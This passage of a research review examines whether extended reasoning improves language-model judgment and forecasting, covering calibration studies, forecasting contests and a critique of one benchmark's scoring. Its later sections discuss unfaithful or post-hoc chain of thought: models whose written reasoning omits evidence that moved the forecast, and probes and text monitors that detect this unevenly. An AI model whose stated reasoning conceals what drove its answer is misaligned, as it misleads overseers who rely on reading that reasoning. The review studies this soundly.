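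A regression can learn the right weights when they are unknown. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) describes a method in which a model answers smaller questions about each case and a logistic regression combines the answers. The regression also learns whether each cue raises or lowers the predicted probability, which a plain average can't do.

### Vivid and irrelevant details

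Claude Opus 4's reasoning treated nine hours of exercise as a concern, which suggests that longer reasoning might give extra weight to striking details. If so, adding an emotional but uninformative detail should change a model's predictions, and change them more when the model reasons for longer. Few experiments have tested even whether such details change predictions.

Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*. They wrote fictional case histories of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD. Physicians, psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated how well each person functioned and decided whether the person needed long-term care or assistance. Some versions of a case put the negative details first instead of spreading them evenly. Others included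 a photograph of the person looking distressed instead of calm or happy.

Neither change significantly affected the models or the 35 human experts. This is some evidence against the idea that vivid details easily sway current models, but the samples were small, and Wodziński and colleagues acknowledge that the changes may have been too subtle. They also did not vary the amount of reasoning, and because the cases were invented, no real outcome could show who was right.

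They did find that ratings of functioning were unrelated to decisions about support in both groups, which they call inconsistency. But they seem to have compared each rater's overall ratings with that rater's number of "yes" decisions. A strict rater might give everyone low ratings but approve support only for the worst cases, while a lenient rater might give high ratings but approve support in most cases. Both could decide every case in line with their own ratings, and the comparison would still show no relationship, or even the opposite of the expected one.

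When the researchers asked open-ended questions, most models, like most physicians, defined basic needs as eating, washing, dressing and moving around, while most psychologists also included communication and relationships. The models also approved support less often than the psychologists did. So the models may have left out a cue that one group of experts considered important, which would be a problem with how they weighted the cues rather than with how vivid the cues were.

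Irrelevant text can reduce accuracy on questions with known answers. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) reports this for medical exam questions, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports it for legal questions, even when the extra sentences only describe beautiful scenery. The effect depends on the kind of text, however. When Gema and colleagues added remarks about philosophy or human psychology to their counting questions, accuracy fell by no more than about 2 percentage points at any reasoning length, much less than with the mathematical distractions. The remarks were colorful but did not look like part of a calculation, so details may do more harm by seeming relevant to the question than by being vivid.

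A weak but relevant cue can also dilute a strong one. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze from a text description, an image or both. It was almost perfect with the text alone and much worse with the image alone, so it should have nearly ignored the image when it had both. Instead, it gave the image too much weight, much as Shanteau's participants did with uninformative beads.

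Sometimes a model relies on a cue that nobody meant to provide. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) describes tests in which language models compared two items on a numerical measure. The researchers fitted a regression to each model's choices, much as Goldberg did with each psychologist's ratings. The only inputs were which item came first, which was better known, and which was more strongly associated with words about size. For the smallest models, these superficial cues predicted the choices better than the numbers the models gave for the two items. Small models can therefore have relevant knowledge and not use it in a judgment.

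### Neglecting the base rate

Judges who give too much weight to the details of a case often give too little to the base rate. Suppose 25% of parolees fail, and a warning sign appears in the files of 60% of those who fail and 30% of those who succeed. For a parolee with the warning sign, the correct probability of failure is

(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 40%.

Someone who ignored the base rate and considered only that the sign is twice as common among failures would say 67%.

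*CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites 2022 work by Lampinen and colleagues, who found that writing out a chain of thought reduced but did not eliminate errors in reasoning about probability. Both tested models that are now very old, and today's reasoning models can easily do the calculation above when a question supplies all three percentages.

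A list of cues rarely comes with a base rate, though. In the household survey, GPT-4 would have had to recall how common smoking is among people like the one described, and give that rate more weight than the details of the person's life. A longer chain of thought gives a model more room to recall the base rate, but also to discuss the details. The grade task suggests that the details can have more influence on the prediction, but it didn't test base rates directly.

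## Models forecasting real events and stating probabilities

The grades, wages and survey answers in the studies above already existed when the models predicted them. Forecasting a real event is different because nobody knows the answer yet, and the forecaster can often look for more information. By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people. It is much less clear how much of their success comes from reasoning.

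### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot led the summer contest on August 20, 2026, with 661 points. The best person had 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In October, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems had finished first and second. No AI had won the contest before. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

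Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a tournament that compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Metaculus reported that in the spring 2026 season, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the professionals answered 99 of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

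| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These scores are logarithmic, so a gap of 20 points means the professionals gave roughly 22% more probability to what happened, such as 61% instead of 50%. A gap of 0.26 points is about the difference between 50.1% and 50%.

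The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935), but a near tie on a limited number of questions doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the ten best, probably because many of the weaker bots made the same errors.

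The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result on different questions. Its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison is less direct than FutureEval's.

### More than a chain of thought

An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a scaffold, software that takes the model through research steps and gives it tools such as web search (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), winning bots typically use several research sources, combine several forecasts and then adjust the result. Any of these steps could explain a bot's success, even if longer reasoning added nothing.

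Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in the spring tournament and compared their answers with the scores of 42 bots. Bots whose makers had concentrated on research did slightly better than those whose makers had concentrated on reasoning (a correlation of .26). Having the model criticize its own forecast made no clear difference (−.07). Using GPT-5.4 for the final prediction had the strongest correlation with score, .42. But none of the correlations remained statistically significant after correction for the 33 features tested.

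Bots that checked similar questions or prediction markets also tended to score higher (.34). People bet on events in prediction markets, so the prices reflect the bettors' forecasts. Some of these bots' accuracy may therefore come partly from human forecasters.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models without search, giving them only the questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. On up to 1,502 questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.216, so the models' knowledge of the world improved their scores by only about 0.03. Some of their training data ran past June 2025, so their advantage may have been even smaller on events not covered by that data.

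### GPT-5.4 with less time to think

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about reasoning. The study varied the effort of a single model, GPT-5.4, on questions about real events whose answers nobody yet knew. The model alternated between reasoning and searching the web, then stated a probability.

At medium effort, this simple forecaster was already more accurate than the market on Polymarket questions that resolved in April and May 2026. Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.149 for the market's prices at the time of each forecast. On sports questions, both scored about 0.254, slightly worse than always answering 50%, so neither the forecasts nor the prices seem to have contained much useful information about those games.

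The researchers then ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort on 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May. Its forecasts were much worse at low effort. They worsened much less with a more structured method that makes the model start from a calculated probability.

This is the most relevant of the effort studies for someone who uses a model to forecast events, because it combined a strong model, web search and real outcomes. Its result goes against the idea that thinking less would help. But 90 questions is a small sample. If the forecast for an event that doesn't happen changed from 10% to 90%, the squared error on that question would rise from 0.01 to 0.81, and the average over all 90 questions would rise by about 0.009. Two such changes would raise the average by more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and the market in the main test.

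The number of searches also varied with effort. GPT-5.4 may have done badly at low effort because it found less information, rather than because it thought less about what it found. A cleaner test would give the model the same search results at every effort level. The distinction hardly matters to someone choosing a setting, since low effort means both less searching and less thinking.

### Reasoning about stocks

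Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, kept the information fixed. Three fairly small or cheap models, DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 100 U.S. stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. A high score meant the model expected the stock to do better than the others over the next five days. A fixed program then bought the ten highest-scoring stocks, bet against the ten lowest-scoring, and held each position for five days.

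Chen and Wang tested each model with three kinds of input: statistics on past prices and trading, news about the companies, and the same news with names and dates removed. Removing them made it harder for a model to recall what had happened to a company in 2024. For each model and input, they compared low reasoning effort with none. Gemini has no setting that guarantees zero reasoning, so they used its minimal setting instead.

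None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain after trading costs. Low effort returned more in six and less in three, but every result was compatible with no difference.

The results were also compatible with large differences. The most precise comparison put the effect of reasoning between a loss of 4.3 and a gain of 4.4 basis points a day, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. A gain of 4 basis points a day adds up to about 10 percentage points over 250 trading days. A year of stock returns is too noisy to rule out a gain of that size.

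The three GPT-5.6 comparisons also provide almost no evidence about long deliberation. At low effort, the model wrote only about 92 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, for each group of 25 stocks, going by the study's totals. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 tokens per group across its low, high and maximum settings.

Chen and Wang also ran each model three times on 48 of the trading days. With the anonymous news, DeepSeek did about 9 basis points a day worse at low effort than with no reasoning (95% confidence interval, 1.8 to 16.2 worse). It did worse in all three runs. On the same days, maximum effort did not reliably beat no reasoning with any kind of input.

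The loss is real for those days but may not occur on others. Over the full year, the same comparison showed a small gain of 1.4 basis points. Repeating a run averages out the model's randomness, but every run uses the same market data. Chen and Wang also made nine such comparisons, one for each model and input. If reasoning had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about one in eight.

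Repeated runs of the other models show that a single run can be misleading. With anonymous news, GPT-5.6's three runs on the same days gave a gain of 5.8 basis points and losses of 6.7 and 2.4, so one run alone could have made reasoning look either valuable or harmful.

A benefit from reasoning is also especially hard to find in stock picking, because other traders have usually acted on public news already, which leaves little for a model to discover by thinking about it. Of the 18 portfolios in the main comparison, 13 lost money on average after costs. Chen and Wang cite two earlier trading studies that likewise found no clear benefit from reasoning. Together, these studies are a good reason to test whether more reasoning helps in stock trading before paying for it, but they are weak evidence about whether it helps predict elections or product launches.

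### Estimates with a stated range

A forecaster can also express uncertainty as a range. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models, at different effort levels, 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Each model gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

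The models' ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. More effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but the ranges did not contain the true value significantly more often. Two models without a reasoning mode were similarly overconfident, so reasoning can't be the only cause.

Hobor and colleagues found no steady relationship between effort and accuracy when they pooled the nine models, but pooling hides differences between the models. The table shows the median error as a percentage of the true value and the share of questions that a model failed to answer properly.

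| Model | Error, low effort | Error, medium | Error, high | Unanswered, low effort | Unanswered, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6% | 39.0% | 37.3% | 16.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 69.4% | 63.5% | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 88.8% | 82.7% | 77.8% | 23.0% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6% | 88.6% | 82.4% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
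| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 5.9% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 88.8% | 0.0% |

All three OpenAI models had smaller errors at higher effort. GPT-5.2 improved the most, almost entirely between low and medium effort. Even after improving, it only roughly matched GPT-4.1, an older model without a reasoning mode, whose median error was 38.7%. Effort made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5, which was far more accurate at every level.

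At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner answered only about one question in nine, usually because it used up its 2,000-token budget first. The questions it did finish were probably the easy ones, so a comparison that left out unanswered questions would make low effort look better than it was and make longer reasoning appear to have ruined the model's estimates. Gemini 3 Pro had a milder version of the same problem.

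These questions test whether a model can recall and combine facts about populations, not whether it can predict events. But forecasting requires estimating base rates. More reasoning helped some models do this and made no difference for others, and it mattered less than the choice of model.

### A rise and fall with the budget

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested more reasoning budgets than the other studies. It used 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists label many conclusions as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels and had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess them, with budgets ranging from zero to 24,576 tokens.

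Without reasoning, the model got 41.7% of the labels right. Its accuracy rose to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. Out of 300 statements, the gain was 10 and the drop from the peak was 28. The gain could easily be due to chance, especially since the peak was the best of many budgets. The drop is more convincing, but accuracy then recovered, so the results don't support a simple rule that more reasoning is worse.

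A larger test gives somewhat better evidence that reasoning can reduce accuracy. Gemini guessed how an international cancer agency had rated the evidence that each of 1,053 substances and exposures causes cancer. Its accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to 62.4% with a small reasoning budget, and was 62.2% with the maximum budget.

Lacombe and colleagues had Gemini choose labels for how confident scientists are in a statement. The labels became too high on average as the reasoning budget grew from zero to a few hundred tokens, and they conclude from this that reasoning makes models overconfident. But Gemini did not state how likely its own labels were to be right, so the study did not measure the model's own calibration. A model could choose labels that are too high and still assign them a low probability of being right.

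With web search, accuracy on the climate statements jumped to 88.3%. But the reports are public and print the label right after each statement, so the model could presumably look many of them up. A search can't find the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, where published sources didn't contain the exact answers, search made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro less accurate.

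### Confidence in wrong answers

A more direct test of calibration is to have a model answer questions and state how sure it is of each answer. Mei, Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini this way at three effort levels in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025). They grouped answers by stated confidence and measured calibration error, the average gap between a group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

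The effect depended on whether reasoning helped the models find the answer. On the GPQA science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly, and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did. A model can't work out an obscure fact it never learned, but further reasoning may make it more confident in a plausible guess. Forecasting without search could have the same problem, since a model can't learn about recent events by reasoning.

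Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. On these, o3-mini's calibration error rose by 7 percentage points from low to high effort, and Claude's rose by 2. These increases overstate the harm. If longer reasoning makes a model right more often, it should become more confident overall, including on some questions it still gets wrong. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of harm because it also includes the right answers.

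Both models date from early 2025, and neither result involves future events. The results suggest that the effect of reasoning on calibration depends on the question, so a general claim based on one benchmark is hard to accept.

### KalshiBench and the meaning of 95%

The best-known claim that extended reasoning worsens calibration in forecasting comes from Nel (2025), *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*. Nel tested five models, without search, on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, about events that resolved in October and November 2025. GPT-5.2, at its extra-high reasoning setting, had by far the worst Brier score, 0.433, although its yes-or-no answers were about as accurate as most of the other models'.

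The design can't establish that, because Nel compared models from five companies without varying any model's reasoning effort. Nel also prompted all five to write out their reasoning before answering, so the study had no condition without reasoning.

The published numbers also show a problem with how Nel scored the forecasts. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions but gave a number below 50 only once. Taken literally, its numbers gave "yes" at least an even chance on at least 230 of the questions it answered "no".

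A much more likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 reported its confidence in its own answer. Suppose it answered "no" and wrote 95, meaning it was 95% sure the event would not happen. If the event didn't happen, the squared error should be 0.05², or 0.0025. Scoring the 95 as the probability of "yes" instead gives 0.95², or 0.9025.

The accuracy figures support this explanation. About 40% of the events happened, so a model that predicted nearly all of them would happen would have been right about 40% of the time, whereas GPT-5.2's answers were right 65.3% of the time.

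The misreading also explains a contradiction between Nel's tables. One implies that GPT-5.2 was wrong in 66.3% of cases when its confidence was at least 90%, while another gives an error rate of 27.7% for confidence above 90%. The higher figure comes from a column labeled "accuracy" that seems to count events that happened instead of correct answers. Across all confidence levels, that column adds up to 121 cases, which matches the number of events that happened, but GPT-5.2 gave 196 correct answers. The lower figure compares the model's answers with the outcomes. An error rate of 27.7% is still far too high for such confident answers.

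The same confusion seems to have affected the other models to different degrees. A model that followed the instructions should give about as many numbers below 50 as "no" answers.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Published Brier score | Average confidence in own answer | Answers right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
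| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |

Claude Opus 4.5, which mostly used the scale as Nel intended, got the best Brier score, and GPT-5.2, which almost never did, got the worst. The published scores therefore depend heavily on how each model interpreted one line of the prompt.

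The last column avoids most of the problem because Nel's average confidence figures appear to count a forecast of 10% as 90% confidence in "no", so they reflect a model's confidence in its own answer however it understood the scale. All five models were overconfident by this measure, GPT-5.2 by 14.8 percentage points. That gap is smaller than Qwen's and much smaller than the calibration error of 39.5 points that Nel reports. A rough recalculation from the error rates at different confidence levels puts GPT-5.2's Brier score near 0.25, still slightly worse than the 0.24 it would have got by stating the base rate every time.

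Nel's claim about reasoning could still be true. The three models that Nel describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning have the three largest gaps in the table, but the five models differ in many other ways.

Nel's other main finding, that four of the five models forecast worse than the base rate, depends on the same faulty scores. Li and colleagues still cited it in 2026 without mentioning the discrepancy.

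## What written reasoning adds to a forecast already formed

Comparing a model's scores at different effort levels shows whether reasoning helped, but not what the reasoning did. It may have led the model to its answer or supplied an argument for an answer the model would have given anyway. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for cases where the answer is fixed before the chain of thought begins. One way to look for it is to compare a model's usual forecast with the one it gives when forced to answer without reasoning.

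### A forecaster made to answer at once

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster, a family of models that the company Eternis trained to forecast. A typical question is where a court hearing will take place. The model gives a short answer and the probability that it is right. Most prompts in the main test included five news articles, and the model couldn't search for more.

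The 32-billion-parameter version answered each of 302 test questions ten times with reasoning and ten times without. On 67% of the questions, its answer without reasoning matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning. Its average stated confidence on each question was also nearly the same either way (rank correlation .90). Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, or about six questions.

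Reasoned answers vary from run to run, so a match of 67% is not necessarily low for a forecast that is supposedly fixed in advance. Even at the least random setting tested, only 66% of the reasoned answers from the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version matched its most common answer to the question. If the larger version is similar, a forced answer was about as typical of the model as a single reasoned one. This comparison is rough because the 67% may be based on the most common of the ten forced answers.

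On a set of questions from early 2026 that came without articles, the match fell to 56%. Reasoning changed more answers there than in the main test, but it didn't correct more of them, and it improved accuracy by less.

Sarfati and colleagues also measured the probabilities the model assigned to candidate answers. Reasoning usually made the leading candidate more probable. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4% of cases and repeated it in 72%. The right answer was usually missing from the candidates to begin with. About two-thirds of the forced answers were wrong, so correcting 4% of them would raise accuracy by roughly 2.7 percentage points, before subtracting any right answers that became wrong after reasoning.

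Reasoning added little for one specialized model with a fixed set of articles. Accuracy still rose slightly, so these results don't show that reasoning makes forecasts worse. GPT-5.4, which forecast much worse at low effort, could also use its reasoning to decide what to search for. And Eternis's training may have taught its model to produce, without reasoning, the kind of forecast that other models need reasoning to produce.

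### Questions that need evidence more than text

The forced answers also gave an early sign of which questions the model would get wrong. The researchers measured how widely the model spread its probability over the eight likeliest answers, using

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i*. If one answer has all the probability, *H* is 0. Two equally likely answers give 0.69, and eight give 2.08. The researchers then divided the questions into three equal groups.

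| Spread of candidate answers | Right when forced | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| Wide | 9% | 13% |

According to the paper, reasoning helps mainly in the middle group, but the wide group gained just as many points. Each group has only about 100 questions, so the gains amount to two to four questions, too few to show where reasoning helps most. The group gains also average more than 3 points, compared with 1.9 overall, so the researchers must have calculated the two sets of figures differently.

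They attribute the model's poor results in the wide group to a lack of evidence. The smaller version was right on 86% to 94% of questions whose articles contained the correct answer, but on 26% to 33% of the others. The articles contained the answer for 16% of the questions in the narrow group and 5% in the wide group.

That difference is too small to explain most of the gap. If having the answer in the articles adds 60 points of accuracy, 11 more such questions per hundred would add less than 7 points, but the accuracy of the forced answers differs by 45 points between the two groups. The rest probably depends on what the model already knew and how predictable the events were. Sarfati and colleagues suggest sending these questions to a search step but did not test it. A search could supply missing facts, but it would help little with events nobody could foresee. More reasoning over the same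 articles is a poor remedy, since it left 87% of the answers in the wide group wrong.

For the narrow group, skipping the reasoning has little effect on accuracy. The researchers trained a classifier to identify from the forced answers when the model could skip it. This saved 30% to 47% of the generated tokens and kept accuracy within about one point of its level with full reasoning.

### Whether the text shows what moved the forecast

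Reasoning that doesn't change the forecast could still accurately describe the evidence behind it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought "necessary" if changing it would change the answer, and "complete" if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. Forced answers test something close to necessity. To test completeness, a researcher can change the evidence and see whether the reasoning changes along with the forecast.

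Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the prompts they gave the smaller version of the model for 354 questions. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs, so a user reading it would have had no sign that the missing article affected the forecast.

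The 23% is a rough estimate. Each probability was an average of three runs, so chance could shift it. If the stated probability for an unchanged prompt varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, chance would produce about as many shifts of more than five points as the researchers found. They also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing its wording, which could miss a change in one decisive sentence. And a model that switched to a different answer but stated the same probability would count as unmoved.

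In another test, the prompts for 489 questions included a misleading article written by Claude Sonnet. On 81% of the questions, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it openly in at least one of three runs. On 15%, it mentioned the article but resisted it. On only 12 questions (2.5%), it adopted the evidence without ever mentioning it.

The researchers looked for citations in one test and for changes in wording in the other, so the results don't show that the model hides real evidence ten times as often as fake evidence. The planted articles do show that a model can disclose its sources in its chain of thought and still be badly mistaken. The model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence.

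A system can do better when its developers design it to track evidence. *DocTrace* (2026) describes one that answers questions about long documents and records which passages it used. Hiding the passages it cited changed 82.8% of its answers, while hiding the same number of uncited passages changed 9.6%. The answer to such a question is usually somewhere in the document, whereas several news articles may each support the same forecast, so removing any one of them might change little even if the model used them all.

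### Reading a forecast from inside the model

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes to estimate the chance that a forecast by the smaller version would be correct. Probes are small classifiers that use the numbers a model's layers produce for each token.

Removing or planting articles tended to shift the probe's estimate and the model's stated probability together. Across 1,792 cases, the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of .57, and their directions matched 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the forecast moved but the reasoning didn't, the directions matched 79% of the time. Changes in the wording of the reasoning correlated with changes in the forecast at only .22, though that figure comes from the removal test alone.

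The researchers call the probe a lie detector, which is too strong, because failing to mention an article isn't a lie and the probe doesn't identify which article mattered. If the probe was applied to the same runs that produced the stated probabilities, its output would also have varied with random differences between runs, so part of the correlation may have nothing to do with the articles.

The probe was also better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model's stated confidence was about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. But the probe was no better at distinguishing right forecasts from wrong ones (both had an area under the curve of 0.76). The comparison also favors the probe because the researchers had fitted it to thousands of real outcomes, which could also be used to correct the stated confidence. When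 the researchers made such a correction for one model in a separate mathematics test, the corrected confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe.

Outside researchers should repeat this work before anyone relies on it. The study's authors come from Eternis, which makes the forecaster, and Goodfire, which develops tools for studying models' internal activity. Goodfire's AI research system ran the experiments, and the authors reviewed the results. Most of the evidence about early forecasts comes from the larger version of the model, while the evidence about omitted articles comes from the smaller one.

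### When the answer does depend on the text

Larger general-purpose models also sometimes settle on an answer early. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained a probe to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the chain of thought. Another language model, acting as a monitor, tried to predict the answer from the text written so far. The paper shares two authors with the Eternis study, so the two aren't independent.

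On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe could often identify the final answer long before the monitor could. For a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence from the start, but the model still went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

On GPQA's hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became readable to the probe only gradually, and the text revealed it at nearly the same rate. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning, where zero means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so even on hard questions the monitor's accuracy rose more slowly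 than the probe's.

"Performative" may be the wrong word for some of this reasoning. A model that already favors an answer can still use the text to check it, which is useful even if the check seldom changes anything. On a question about Python, DeepSeek-R1 leaned toward an answer that was right only for an older version of the language. It identified the difference late in its reasoning, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Signs of reconsidering were about half as common in responses where the probe was highly confident throughout, which suggests they often reflect real uncertainty.

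Being able to read an answer from a model's internal activity doesn't always mean the model has decided on it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes to read that activity just before a model named a wrong candidate. On one artificial reasoning task, the probes identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting the next word. But when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any option. Early commitment plausibly explains that result, though they warn that it doesn't show when the model committed.

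Forcing a model to answer at once avoids the problem of the next word, but it may cause an early decision that the model would not otherwise have made. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, but when it reasoned first, the decision stayed hard to read until near the end of the chain of thought. The 67% match for Eternis-Forecaster shows that the model usually gives the same forecast with and without reasoning, but not that the forecast already existed when the reasoning began.

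Changing a model's internal activity gives more direct evidence. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the internal activity toward the opposite decision reversed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often justified the new choice. A fluent argument for a decision is therefore weak evidence that the argument led to the decision.

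Changing the written reasoning can show that the answer does depend on it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains of thought, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer 4% of the time on school mathematics, 22% on MMLU and 41% on harder reasoning problems. The errors used for mathematics were mostly of a different kind from those used for the other tasks, but when Jia and Mu also put numerical errors into harder arithmetic problems, the model answered wrongly 65% of the time. The models were small, and one trained to reason at length was less likely to follow the false step.

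Longer reasoning can also make a model's success harder to predict. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict from the prompt alone whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve mathematics problems. As reasoning effort went from low to high, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the area under the curve for a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. That drop would make sense if more of the outcome depended on the reasoning itself. However, a more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information may have been present from the start in a form the linear probe couldn't detect.

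Forecasting depends less on written reasoning than hard mathematics does, probably because it is hard for different reasons. A question about where a court hearing will take place has few of the intermediate steps that make written reasoning so useful in a long calculation. Forecasts that do need calculation, such as projecting a company's annual sales from its monthly figures, may benefit more from reasoning than the Eternis results suggest.

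### Doctors and their first impressions

People also tend to keep their first answer after writing out their reasoning. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave 186 students four fictional cases to diagnose. Some wrote down only their first impression. Others also listed evidence for and against it, did the same for either two or six alternatives, and then gave a final diagnosis.

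The students who reflected kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Of their 70 changes, 30 corrected a mistake and 40 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Their final diagnoses were right 41% or 42% of the time, compared with 47% for students who gave only a first impression. These differences could easily be due to chance, so the study shows no benefit from reflection but doesn't establish harm.

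Eternis-Forecaster is only partly like the students. They had written down a diagnosis before they began to reflect, so they may have been defending it. The model's forced answers came from separate runs, so they could not influence its reasoning. It probably reached the same forecast because it used the same articles and general knowledge in each run. The model's "first impression" also came after it had processed every article, so it was more like a doctor's opinion after reading the whole file than a hunch when the patient walks in.

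Doctors can also gather new evidence, and a first impression can affect what they look for. In *The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers* (Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues, 2017), 90 British family doctors held simulated consultations. Their first impressions were strongly associated with their later diagnoses, and the number of questions they asked about cancer accounted for 29% of that association. Eternis-Forecaster couldn't make this kind of error because it couldn't ask for more evidence. A model that searches the web could, if its first guess determined what it searched for.

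New evidence can also correct a first impression. *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess* found that doctors' guesses in the first minutes with chest pain patients matched the diagnosis a year later only 51% of the time, and that further investigation improved considerably on those guesses. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, another experiment with simulated patients, physicians changed their initial diagnosis 48% of the time, far more often than Lambe's students did.

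## Checks and remedies for someone relying on a model's forecast

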